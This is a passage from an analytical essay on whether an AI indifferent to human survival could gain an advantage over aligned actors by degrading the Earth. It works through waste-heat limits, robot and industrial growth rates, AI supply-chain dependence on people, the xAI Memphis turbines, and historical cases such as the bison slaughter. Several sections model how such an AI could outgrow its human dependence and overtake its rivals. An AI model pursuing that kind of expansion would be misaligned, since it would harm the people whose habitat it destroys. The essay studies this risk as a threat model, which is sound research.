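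Solar power also needs a lot of land. The panels in this example would cover a tenth of the Earth's surface, an area equal to a third of all its land. Panels covering an area equal to the world's cropland, only about 15 million square kilometres, would yield at most 1,000 TW of electricity, or 50 times humanity's present energy use. They would also darken the Earth's surface, warming the planet by less than 1 K. A solar-powered industry could therefore need as much land as all the world's fields after energy use had doubled fewer than six times, when the heat would still be tolerable. It might well build in deserts or at sea first, but an AI that gave no weight to food would have little reason to avoid flat, sunny farmland with roads and water nearby.

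### One budget for everyone

*Q* is a total for the planet. Suppose ten countries each release 1 W/m², and together they warm the Earth by 3 K. If one of them doubles its industry, it keeps all the new factories, but the whole planet warms by another 0.3 K. All ten therefore have the same incentive to expand, including those whose governments want their citizens to live.

Aligned actors can offset a rival's growth by cutting their own, but only until they have nothing left to cut. If an indifferent actor alone released 10 W/m² of heat, the planet would be 3 K warmer even if the others switched off every machine they own.

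How much the indifferent actor gains depends on what the others do. Suppose it holds 1% of an industry that has just reached the 3 K ceiling, and the aligned actors stop there. If it alone keeps growing until warming reaches 100 K, it ends up with 98% of all the power on Earth after a little over twelve doublings. If the aligned actors instead move their people into shelters and grow at the same pace, its share stays at 1%. The 54-fold increase in total power between the two limits is therefore decisive only against rivals who keep to the lower limit while someone else breaks it. Those rivals would have some warning, since the indifferent actor needs six to seven doublings before it produces as much heat as everyone else combined.

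*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers whether slow permits for factories and power stations might hold back automated industry. It concludes that if any one country waived the permits and grew as fast as it could, that country would soon have most of the world's industry. The argument concerns permits, but a country that observed a heat limit would fall behind in the same way, which is a reason to expect that someone will break such a limit. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race.

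Infrared satellites would at least make a breach of a heat limit easy to see.

### From doublings to years

Energy use has grown by an average of 2% a year since 1800. At that rate, eight doublings take 280 years. Several researchers expect much faster growth once machines can do physical work without people.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate in two ways how quickly robots could multiply if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. The first way starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half the value of its plant and equipment. If all those goods had been new plant and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could reduce that to a year or less. The second way is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that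 costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in five months. The time and money needed to build new factories lengthen this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it again to about one year.

Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to speed up, because in many industries costs halve each time production has doubled a few times, and cheaper robots multiply faster. They guess that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They suggest that robots might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, an upper limit based on fruit flies, which can do so in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. They describe their work as a rough research note and express little confidence in it.

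A newer estimate, Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), covers the whole economy. It uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces human workers with robots and chips, assumes the economy reinvests everything it makes, and calculates how fast it could grow at most. In this model, output doubles about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time to under two years, and giving up fossil fuels brings it close to two. If half of output went to people's needs instead of growth, doubling would take 20 months, not counting construction delays.

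The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their methods. Both also assume AI that can do nearly all human work, which does not exist yet.

| How fast heat release doubles | Time to 3 K | Time to 12 K | Time to 100 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 70 years (1% growth) | 560 years | 700 years | 960 years |
| Every 35 years (2% growth) | 280 years | 350 years | 480 years |
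| Every 2 years | 16 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| Every year | 8 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| Every year at first, twice as fast after every three doublings | 5.0 years | 5.4 years | 5.7 years |

If industry doubles every one or two years, warming takes about six to twelve years to rise from 3 K to 100 K, the range in which AI systems gain an advantage from indifference to the environment humans need. If growth keeps speeding up, it takes about nine months.

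The times in these rows start when robots begin to multiply by themselves, not today. In *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a mathematical model of robot populations, that happens only once robot-run production makes robots faster than they wear out. Before then, their numbers depend on how many robots people choose to build. Growth can still level off afterwards if it gets harder as the population gets larger, which waste heat could cause.

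It also matters what is doubling. There are so few robots now that their number could double about twenty times before they used as much energy as humanity does, assuming that each needs 100 watts, like a human body. On Davidson and Hadshar's middle estimate, robots would by then be doubling every three days, and the eight doublings that matter for heat would take less than a month. This seems very unlikely to me

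an much for power stations, which are slower to copy than robots. Davidson and Hadshar say themselves that other equipment could hold growth back. Binder's tables include the power stations, and he finds that electricity is slow to start because so much of it already exists. In his model of the transition the supply takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. If it kept doubling every one to two years from there, the full eight doublings would take 12 to 18 years.

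A present-day solar panel needs roughly a year in a sunny place to generate the energy used to make it, so panels alone can't double a power supply much faster than that. Binder's doubling time of one to two years therefore looks like a better guide to how fast heat would increase than the growth rate of fruit flies, unless technology changes a great deal. He thinks it would, because within a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones.

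Warming would also lag behind growth this fast, because the sea takes time to heat up. The formula gives the temperature at which the Earth finally settles. If heat release doubled every year and only the top hundred metres of the ocean had to warm, the actual temperature would be about a year and a half behind the formula. An industry could therefore be well past the ceiling before people felt the full effect. But waste heat stops when the machines stop, unlike CO₂, which stays in the air for centuries. If aligned actors shut down an overheating industry after a few years, most of the warming would probably fade within a few more.

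### The air

Ordinary industry can't come close to using up the oxygen in the air, so using it up isn't a workable way to win a contest.

Burning all the fossil fuel that people could ever extract would consume 1.6% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, according to *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology* (Keeling, Powell and colleagues, 2021). The calculation uses a high estimate of extractable fuel, containing about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. The pressure of oxygen at sea level would fall from 159 to 156.5 millimetres of mercury.

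Losing the forests wouldn't suffocate anyone either. If all photosynthesis stopped and every plant, soil and patch of permafrost decayed, that would use another 435 petamoles of oxygen, or 1.2% of what is in the air. Together, the two losses would reduce the oxygen in each breath about as much as moving 240 metres uphill. Plants make oxygen, but nearly all of it is used up when dead plant matter decomposes. The large stock in the air built up over millions of years because a little of that matter was buried before it could decompose.

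The geochemist Wallace Broecker made this argument in *Science* in 1970, and its basic point remains valid, according to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Broecker later repeated it for general readers in *Et tu, O2?*, adding that burning all the trees and soil matter as well would still use only a few percent of the oxygen. A more recent projection showed much larger losses, but Keeling and colleagues reject it because it extends a curve fitted to recent measurements without accounting for fuel running out.

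The CO₂ from the same fires would do harm much sooner. In a high-emissions scenario that Keeling and colleagues examine, oxygen pressure falls by 1.3 millimetres of mercury by 2300, too little for a healthy person to notice. Meanwhile, CO₂ reaches about 1,200 parts per million, more than four times its pre-industrial level, and the planet warms by 5.2 K.

Toxic pollution would also harm people sooner than oxygen loss would. Oxygen makes up a fifth of the air, so changing its level noticeably takes a huge mass of material, whereas many pollutants are harmful at tiny concentrations. Dirty air already kills millions of people a year while the oxygen level stays practically the same. Unlike heat, pollution depends on how industry works as well as how large it is. Filters can remove soot from a chimney's smoke, but the heat from computation has to go somewhere colder. Industry with good filters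 could grow a hundredfold and leave the air cleaner than it is now, but if its emissions were left uncontrolled, it could make the air dangerous without growing at all.

Farming may fail first, because people can filter the air in a house much more easily than they can replace a wheat field. Losing fields to solar panels, mines and factories would cause hunger while the outdoor air was still breathable and the temperature bearable, so industry can be deadly even below the heat ceiling.

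### Machines that consume living things

The most extreme form of side-effect destruction would not need ordinary factories, because the machines would copy themselves using living things as raw material. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000) asked how fast microscopic robots of this kind could consume the whole biosphere. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating an ecosystem. Nobody has built such a robot, and Freitas thought that making one would take long, deliberate effort and was very unlikely to happen by accident.

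He found that heat is one of the tightest limits. He estimated that, with foreseeable designs, taking living matter apart and building machines from it would release around 100 million joules per kilogram. If the robots kept the warming to about 4 K, their work would take around 20 months. Working faster would make the planet hotter and the robots easier to detect. He therefore concluded that careful monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond.

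The 20 months seem to cover only the last doubling of the robots' numbers. Freitas says elsewhere in the paper that the whole heat-limited phase takes about twice as long as its last doubling, which would make it around three years. During that last doubling, the robots would release nearly 10,000 TW, about 500 times what humanity releases today. He also left out the warming effect of greenhouse gases, which would make the robots even hotter and more conspicuous.

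In an online reply, Peter McCluskey objected that the heat limit applies only to consuming biomass completely, and that machines could do damage people would regard as total destruction while releasing much less heat. His reasoning is sound, and it weakens Freitas's assurance that heat would always give enough warning. The limit still holds for an AI whose goal is to obtain the material rather than to do harm.

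Such an AI would gain little energy from burning the biosphere. By Freitas's figures, burning every living thing would release about 10²³ joules. Sunlight delivers that much to the Earth in under a week, and an industry at the 3 K ceiling would use that much in about seven months. Living things also contain useful carbon, but coal contains about ten times as much. The AI might still clear the forests to get at the ground underneath.

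Some hazards to life need hardly any industry to spread. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned about bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They could not rule out that such bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Machines have no tissues for the bacteria to infect. The researchers judged that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create them. An October 2026 *Straits Times* article, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, reports that experts think there is still time to put safeguards in place, though perhaps not for long.

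A living hazard of this kind gets its energy from its surroundings and copies itself, so the heat ceiling does not usefully limit it. Whoever released it would not need a large share of the world's industry, and satellites monitoring waste heat would not detect it.

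## What AI systems themselves need from the Earth today

For now, AI needs a living Earth, because the computers that run it come from a supply chain full of people, and those people need nearly everything the biosphere provides. The computers themselves don't breathe, and mirror bacteria couldn't infect them. Some parts of the premise that AI can do without a living Earth are therefore much closer to true than others.

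### From ore to a running model

| Link | Does it need living ecosystems? | Does it need a stable climate? | Does it need human workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Hardly | Floods and storms stop work | Yes |
| Chip factories | Only indirectly, through clean reservoirs | Drought and power cuts stop work | Yes |
| Electricity | Not from gas, nuclear or solar plants | Heat, storms and low rivers cut supply | Yes |
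| Cooling | No | Heat waves overload it | Mostly for repairs |
| Clean air for hardware | No | Smoke, dust and salt make it harder | To change filters |
| Repair | No | Storms block access | Yes |

Chipmakers' suppliers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, and most of that quartz comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024 and stopped both companies that mine there. The larger one restarted after about two weeks, and stocks elsewhere in the supply chain covered the gap. Although quartz does not depend on living things, the mines could not operate without roads, electricity and staff who could get to work.

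Chip factories rinse their silicon with ultrapure water, which they make by removing practically every mineral, particle and microbe from ordinary reservoir water. In 2021, after a year without the usual typhoon rain, Taiwan's government stopped irrigating about a fifth of the island's irrigated farmland so that households and factories would have enough water. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, also bought water by the truckload. The government compensated the farmers, but it had still put chip factories ahead of their fields when both needed the same water.

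A data centre can use electricity from any source. Gas turbines need oxygen from the air to burn their fuel, but reactors and solar panels don't. Living things can also disrupt power generation. In August 2025 a swarm of jellyfish clogged the water intakes of the Gravelines nuclear plant in France and shut down four reactors. Six weeks earlier the plant's operator, EDF, had stopped a reactor at Golfech because the river Garonne was approaching the 28 °C limit set by French rules. The limit exists to protect river life, so an operator that didn't care about river life could have kept the reactor running.

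Computer hardware needs clean, dry air, because salt, damp and sulphur gases corrode the metal in circuit boards and dust blocks the flow of cooling air. It does not need oxygen. In 2018 Microsoft sank 855 servers off the Orkney islands in a sealed steel tube full of dry nitrogen, which would suffocate a person within minutes. When the tube was raised two years later, six servers had failed, compared with eight out of 135 similar servers on land (0.7% against 5.9%). Microsoft's engineers thought the nitrogen had helped, as had the absence of people bumping into the equipment. The numbers are small, and the servers depended on people to build the tube and power it from the shore.

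Machines are also getting better at tolerating heat. In June 2026 the chip designer Nvidia introduced AI servers that can run at 45 °C, according to Euro.cz's *Vedra, z nichž se potí i datová centra*, a Czech report on the summer's heat waves. That is the temperature of the liquid that cools the chips, as Patria.cz's *Vedra testují digitální infrastrukturu* explains, and each extra degree saves about 4% of the energy spent on cooling, so ten degrees would save about a third. Outdoor air at 40 °C could probably cool such a server without refrigeration, but people can't work long in that heat, and in humid air it can kill them.

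### Failures in heat, storms and cold

Most existing equipment is less tolerant of heat. In June 2026, when temperatures in Britain were at 35 °C and above, the chillers failed in a data centre at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth. The hospital declared a critical incident and postponed some appointments and procedures, according to *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* on the Russian-language technology site ServerNews.

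Something similar had happened in London in July 2022, when heat shut down the data centres of the Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals. The failure cost £1.4 million, and full recovery took six weeks. The disruption delayed care more than a hundred times, and one patient did not get an organ transplant in time. Elsewhere in the city, staff sprayed rooftop cooling equipment with hoses.

The same weather disrupts power supplies. In Turin in May 2026, temperatures of about 38 °C overheated underground cables and caused repeated power cuts. Extreme cold can also cause outages. When a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid in February 2021, Samsung's chip factory in Austin lost power and took more than a month to return to normal, at a cost of roughly $300 million.

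Over the last three years, severe weather caused a third of the losses that the insurer Zurich covered on US data centres under construction, according to The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the climate-risk firm First Street that 79% of the world's data-centre capacity faces elevated risk from hazards such as floods, high winds and wildfires. Hale (2026), in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard*, puts more than half at risk from rising temperatures, drought and water stress. These two estimates measure exposure to hazards, and an exposed site can still run for decades without trouble.

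The documented failures lasted days or weeks, and they are not evidence that a few degrees of warming would end computing. But each time the damage was local, so crews and spare parts could come from unaffected areas. An AI that damaged the whole planet's environment at once would lose that help.

### Getting by without people

AI systems depend on electricians, miners and chip engineers to keep them running. An AI that ruined the human habitat would start losing these workers, and it would still need them unless machines could sustain themselves without people.

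Fault records from a 2024 training run give a rough estimate of how long AI systems could run on the processors they already have. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a processor, about 9% would have failed per year, and half would have failed after seven and a half years. Many faulty processors probably worked again after a restart, so the true loss may be slower, although old chips may also fail more often.

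Without people to run the infrastructure, a data center would probably lose electricity before its chips failed. Gas stops flowing when nobody maintains the pipelines and compressors, and a grid without operators could fail within days. A solar-powered site with batteries might run much longer.

This weakens the reassurance slightly, because an AI wouldn't strictly need to pass Cotra's test of indefinite self-copying on the day it acted. It would need enough robots to keep the power on, and existing chips that would last long enough for it to build whatever was still missing. That would be very risky, since being unable to make one necessary material or machine in time would stop it permanently.

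Nobody has publicly shown a set of factories that makes its own robots, chips and power equipment without people, and today's robots are a long way from doing so. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Most are arms bolted in place that repeat programmed movements. South Korea, which uses robots most intensively, had about one robot for every ten factory workers in 2023. Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces, with overhead carriers moving the wafers, but TSMC still employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024.

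Robot counts are weak evidence about the future, though, because better software could get far more work out of the same robot arms. This is partly why Cotra and Lee can look at the same industry and disagree by decades.

Heavy equipment is a bottleneck even for rich buyers. Buyers of some large gas turbines wait more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The rocket company SpaceX has started making its own turbine blades to speed up deliveries to its AI business, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. An AI trying to replace human industry would also have to make turbine blades, or find a power source that doesn't need them.

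### The footprint so far

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centres used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and could use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030, drawing on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's June 2026 report among other sources. The International Energy Agency put the worldwide share at about 1.5% in 2024, or 415 terawatt-hours, and the resulting emissions at around 180 million tonnes of CO₂, about 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. These totals include a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

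Using 415 terawatt-hours a year releases heat at an average rate of 0.047 TW. All human energy use releases about 400 times as much, and the 3 K heat ceiling is about 100,000 times as high.

Water use is also modest nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed about 800 billion more. American farmers withdraw more than 66 billion litres for irrigation in about four hours. A town in a dry region that shares its aquifer with a large data centre could still run short of water.

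The direction of growth is more worrying than the present level. Qiang and colleagues report that US developers' planned gas-fired capacity for directly powering data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Developers will probably not build all of this capacity, but nearly half of the proposed equipment would pollute more per unit of electricity than a modern combined-cycle gas plant.

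### The gas turbines around Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs its chatbot, Grok, on two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, and xAI started sooner by bringing in gas turbines, many of them on trailers. Turbines like these emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a catalyst system in the exhaust, can remove about 90% of the NOx.

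According to the civil rights organisation NAACP, aerial photographs from March 2025 showed 35 turbines at Colossus 1, none of which had a permit. County officials said the turbines didn't need one, Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports. University of Tennessee researchers analysed satellite data for TIME and found that average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis had risen by only 3% since the site opened, but peaks right around the site had risen by 79%. In June 2025 the city published tests of ten pollutants and called none of the levels dangerous. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, objected that the tests had left out a key pollutant (De Chant, 2025, *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions*). The county permitted 15 turbines that July, and xAI removed the other 20.

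Colossus 2 is larger. Its turbines are about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environment department accepted that they were mobile and temporary and needed no air permit. The company had 27 turbines there at first and 69 a year later, with a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts. Only 14 of the 69 had SCR.

Satellites can detect the effect. Qiang and colleagues found that from April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines was about half again as high as in the same period of the two previous years, after adjusting for changes in the surrounding area. No other site among 656 urban locations in the US had shown such an anomalous increase in any year since 2020. The increase grew as turbines were added, and it shifted with the wind. About 116,000 people live in the hotspot. Two thirds of them live in Tennessee, and three quarters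 are Black. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that has been active recently is 25 km away.

Estimates of how much the turbines emit are much further apart:

| Estimate | NOx, kg per hour |
|---|---|
| Limit for the 41 permanent turbines due to replace them | 47 |
| Inventory by Qiang and colleagues, April to July 2026 | 216 |
| xAI's own emission data, via the Nashville radio station WPLN | about 455 |
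| Environmental Integrity Project, also via WPLN | about 550 |
| Satellite estimate (Gauld, Varon and colleagues), after February 2026 | 870 ± 165 |

The highest figure comes from Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*. They rotated hourly satellite images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two-week periods, and calculated how much gas crossed a series of lines downwind. At seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys, this method had underestimated emissions by an average factor of 1.78, so they scaled up the Southaven result by that factor. Without the correction, their estimate would be 489 kg, still more than twice the lowest estimate.

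Qiang and colleagues instead multiplied each turbine's expected emissions by its running time. As a check, they combined scheduled gas deliveries with test results for similar turbines and got 181 to 309 kg of NOx an hour for late summer. For Gauld and colleagues to be right, the turbines would have to produce several times more NOx from their gas than those tests suggest. That could happen if the turbines run badly, but a correction that works for isolated power plants may also be wrong for a city. Continuous exhaust monitors could show which estimate is right, but the temporary turbines don't have them. By either estimate, the fleet emits several times the permanent plant's limit.

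Using their lower emissions figure, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the pollution causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, four fifths of them outside Mississippi. The estimate covers only fine particles that form from NOx, not ozone or childhood asthma. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the satellite figure would imply about 18 a year.

The Southern Environmental Law Center calculated that 59 of the turbines running full time would also release greenhouse gases equivalent to 7 to 8 million tons of CO₂ a year. According to WPLN, that would make the xAI site the second-largest climate polluter in Tennessee, behind one coal plant.

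The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, alleging that xAI was running a power plant without Clean Air Act permits. According to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, by the NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice, the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of NOx and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. The lawyers want the court to shut down the unpermitted turbines, impose fines and order the best available pollution controls.

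In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reports that the department argued the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. In January, however, the Environmental Protection Agency had written that it treats even portable turbines as stationary sources, a rule that the law firm Greenberg Traurig said seemed to contradict the government's position.

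At the end of July, Mississippi's regulators agreed a timetable with xAI for retiring the turbines, allowing some to stay up to five months past the original deadline (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). They amended the agreement in September. The authorisations for all the turbines with SCR, which are the cleanest, now run out at the end of 2026, while most of those without it may stay until 2027, with end dates between March and July.

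The court has mostly sided with the NAACP so far. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the suit (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). On 30 October she ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's clean-air plan, so the suit could continue. She had not yet decided whether to order them shut off while the case proceeds. A month later the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

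### From human-run to AI-run expansion

Memphis shows that a company run by people, with no unaligned AI involved, will accept dirty air for its neighbours in order to build faster, and that a government may defend this as a matter of national security. At this level of damage, then, anyone can use this strategy, much as Christiano's assumption says.

It also gives one of the few real prices for limiting pollution. Qiang and colleagues estimate that selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on new turbines costs about $13,000 to $14,000 per tonne of NOx removed over 30 years. At that price, controlling NOx from the turbines in their inventory would cost a little over $20 million a year, though SCR costs more per tonne on turbines that will soon be removed. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment at Southaven, so the annual cost would be about 0.1% of that investment. A cost that small would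 make little difference in the growth model with two groups.

In that model, a delay of a few months in every doubling matters far more than the added expense, so time may be the bigger concern. Nobody has published how long SCR would have delayed Colossus 2, but seven of the first eight turbines on the site had it, so the delay may not have been very long.

The xAI case can't show what an AI-run industry would do once it no longer needed workers or permission, because xAI's managers need breathable air, its engineers need somewhere to live, and its neighbours can sue. The case also provides no evidence about deliberate destruction, since xAI wanted electricity and gained nothing from the pollution.

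### Are ore and energy the missing limits?

One criticism of AI-safety research in 2026 is that researchers worry about what AI systems will do but forget to ask whether there are enough energy, ore and working ecosystems to build them. In Chile's copper mines, for example, energy use rose by 46% between 2003 and 2013 while output rose by 30%, so each tonne of copper took about 12% more energy.

The critics' claim is too broad as a description of the whole field. Critch and Krueger built an argument on the physical conditions people need, and Binder's growth model includes mines and power stations. But the critics have a point about tables of what industries buy from each other, which don't record how much ore is left.

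Roughly 450 million tonnes of copper are in use. The US Geological Survey has estimated that another 5.6 billion tonnes remain in the ground, including undiscovered deposits. If copper use grew in step with industry, all of this copper would be in use after fewer than four doublings, while the heat ceiling allows eight. Engineers can replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant, and ordinary rock contains copper at roughly a hundredth of the concentration in today's ore. So a shortage of ore probably won't stop growth, but it could slow growth well before heat does.

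The critics also ask whether safety measures designed for a world with working institutions would survive crop failures and blackouts. They may be right to worry, but so far there is little evidence either way.

Scarce ore affects habitat asymmetry in two opposite ways. Like any early limit on growth, it favours whoever starts ahead. But poorer ore also produces more waste. At 0.5% copper, a mine has to dig up about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and the waste can leak acid into rivers for decades. Anyone who wants people to live downstream has to contain it. An indifferent AI could skip the containment, and would save more by doing so as the ore got worse.

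## Historical cases of destroying an environment that others depended on

Unlike xAI at Memphis, some groups in history stood to gain from destroying an environment that another group depended on. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence about habitat asymmetry, although nearly all involved humans on both sides.

### The bison of the Great Plains

People on the Great Plains of North America hunted bison for at least 10,000 years. In the nineteenth century, nations such as the Lakota and the Comanche still relied on bison for most of their food, and for clothing, tents and tools. American settlers ate beef and grain, so they could do without bison.

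About 10 to 15 million bison remained around 1865. By the late 1880s fewer than 100 lived wild on the Plains, and hunters had done most of the killing in little more than ten years. *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor, 2011) traces the slaughter to tanners in England and Germany, who found a cheap way to turn bison hide into industrial leather in 1870 or 1871. The world market for hides was so large that millions of extra ones hardly lowered the price, so a glut never made hunting unprofitable. Nobody owned the herds, so a hunter who held back only left more animals for other hunters. Taylor estimates that the United States exported about six million bison hides between 1871 and 1883, which implies nearly nine million dead animals.

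He considers the evidence against the US Army far weaker. The historian David Smits argued in 1994 that the army encouraged the slaughter in order to defeat the Plains nations. Commanders believed that Native people would not settle on reservations while they could still hunt, and some generals urged their troops to shoot bison for food, sport or "practice". Smits quotes one officer as saying, "Every buffalo dead is an Indian gone." Nobody has found a written order for extermination, but according to a column in the newspaper Connect Savannah, Smits notes that General Philip Sheridan tended to give embarrassing orders orally. Another historian, William Dobak, objected to Smits's use of private journals, arguing that "memoirists are not under oath".

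Hide exports from the northern bison herd were only a tenth of those from the southern one. In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023) suggest that soldiers in the north may have killed bison without intending to sell the hides. The export figures are weak evidence for this, because a smaller northern herd would also have produced fewer hides.

The hide trade probably explains why the bison were killed so quickly, and government policy helps explain why nobody stopped it. In treaties of the late 1860s, the United States promised several Native nations the exclusive right to hunt the herds, but it did not enforce that right. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to protect bison, but President Grant let it lapse by not signing it. Officials who wanted the herds gone could simply let the hide trade continue. In cases like this, it is hard to tell whether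 the destruction was deliberate or a side effect, even with access to the archives.

### What the loss did to people

Feir and colleagues compared Native nations that had relied on bison and lived where the rapid slaughter took place with nations that had never relied on bison. They used nearly 9,000 of the height records that the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team had collected from Native Americans around the end of the nineteenth century. Height is a useful measure because hunger and illness in childhood stunt growth.

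Before the slaughter, people in the bison nations were about 2.7 cm taller than people in the other nations. The study asks how that gap changed, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, a person's height is

*H* = β × *B* × *L* + nation + age + other factors,

where *B* is 1 for someone from a bison nation and 0 for anyone else, and *L* is 1 for someone born after 1886 and 0 for anyone born earlier. The last herds disappeared in 1883, but pemmican, a mixture of dried bison meat and fat, keeps for about three years. The number β is the extra change in height in the bison nations after the food ran out. It came out at between −2 and −3 cm, so nearly the whole advantage had gone.

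Other records show harm that lasted much longer:

| Outcome | When | Bison nations compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | 1900 | 16 percentage points higher |
| Men reporting an occupation | 1900 | 19 percentage points fewer |
| Income per person | 1945 to 2019 | About 25% lower |

The height result may understate the damage, because the children who died would probably have been shorter than the survivors. The two results for 1900 are less secure because they come from a single census. That rules out comparing the same nations before and after the slaughter, and an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. However, the income gap hardly changes after adjustment for geography, war, railways, the quality of farmland or the Dust Bowl of the 1930s.

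The loss of the bison does not by itself explain an income gap that lasts for more than a century. Native Americans generally needed a government agent's permission to leave a reservation. Some agents resisted Native cattle ranching, which would have suited many hunters' skills, and the government promoted crop farming instead. Banks were also slower to open in the former bison regions, and nations with better access to credit in 1870 later closed more of the income gap. Much of the lasting harm therefore came from the winner's power over the survivors. Aligned actors who lost their farmland but kept their factories and the freedom to use them would be in a much better position.

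### Whether the slaughter decided the contest

On the southern Plains, the loss of the herds and military defeat came close together. According to American Heritage's *Prelude To War*, by the end of the war of 1874–75 the army had subjugated the Cheyennes, Kiowas and Comanches, and the bison were gone from the region. (Feir and colleagues date the complete end of the southern herd to 1879.) But the army also attacked the three nations' supplies directly. In September 1874, soldiers raided a large winter camp in Palo Duro Canyon in Texas, burned its stores and shot more than a thousand captured horses.

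In the north, the army had forced most of the Lakota onto reservations by 1877, about five years before the last Sioux bison hunt. Hunger mattered more for those who held out. The Lakota leader Sitting Bull took his followers to Canada but returned to surrender in 1881, when there was too little left to hunt.

By 1880 the United States had 50 million people, a railway network and a modern arms industry. It would almost certainly have defeated the Plains nations without slaughtering the bison, though probably later and with more difficulty. Dependence on bison had also caused hardship on the Plains before the hide hunters came. *Bison Ecology and Bison Diplomacy* (Flores, 1991) describes Comanches and other peoples of the southern Plains going hungry for lack of bison in the first half of the nineteenth century.

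### Herbicides on rice in Vietnam

Destroying crops in Vietnam turned out much worse for the side that did it. In 1962, American and South Vietnamese forces began spraying herbicides from aircraft onto rice and other crops to deny food to the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south. They sprayed less than 4 square kilometres of cropland in 1962 and 1963 together, and about 460 in 1966 alone. HistoryNet reports that officials from the Pentagon down to field commanders assumed herbicides hurt the guerrillas without doing much harm to local people.

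Two reports from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, contradicted them. *An Evaluation of Chemical Crop Destruction in Vietnam* (Betts and Denton, 1967) drew on 206 interviews, mostly with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors. It calculated that the Viet Cong, who made up 1.6% of South Vietnam's population, needed no more than 3% of its food, even with a generous allowance for waste. If herbicides had destroyed half of all the food in the country, the guerrillas would have needed 6% of the rest, which they could have taxed or seized from farmers and traders.

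The United States was also replacing the lost rice. South Vietnam imported about 670,000 tonnes of rice in 1966, most of it American, while the report's highest estimate of the rice destroyed by spraying that year is 150,000 tonnes. The guerrillas could tax the imported rice too.

Russo (1967), in *A Statistical Analysis of the U.S. Crop Spraying Program in South Vietnam*, tested the effect on rations. He divided the country into 16 regions and calculated the average rice ration that former Viet Cong members reported in each. Three things predicted nearly all the variation between regions:

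- how much rice the region produced per person
- how much it produced per hectare
- how far it was from the Cambodian or Laotian border, across which the guerrillas had stores.

The amount of spraying did not improve the prediction. With only 16 regions, a small effect could easily have gone undetected, so Russo also used the model to estimate how a smaller harvest would affect rations. In the worst-hit region, where spraying destroyed about 23% of the crop, the predicted ration fell by 5%, from 660 grams a day to 627.

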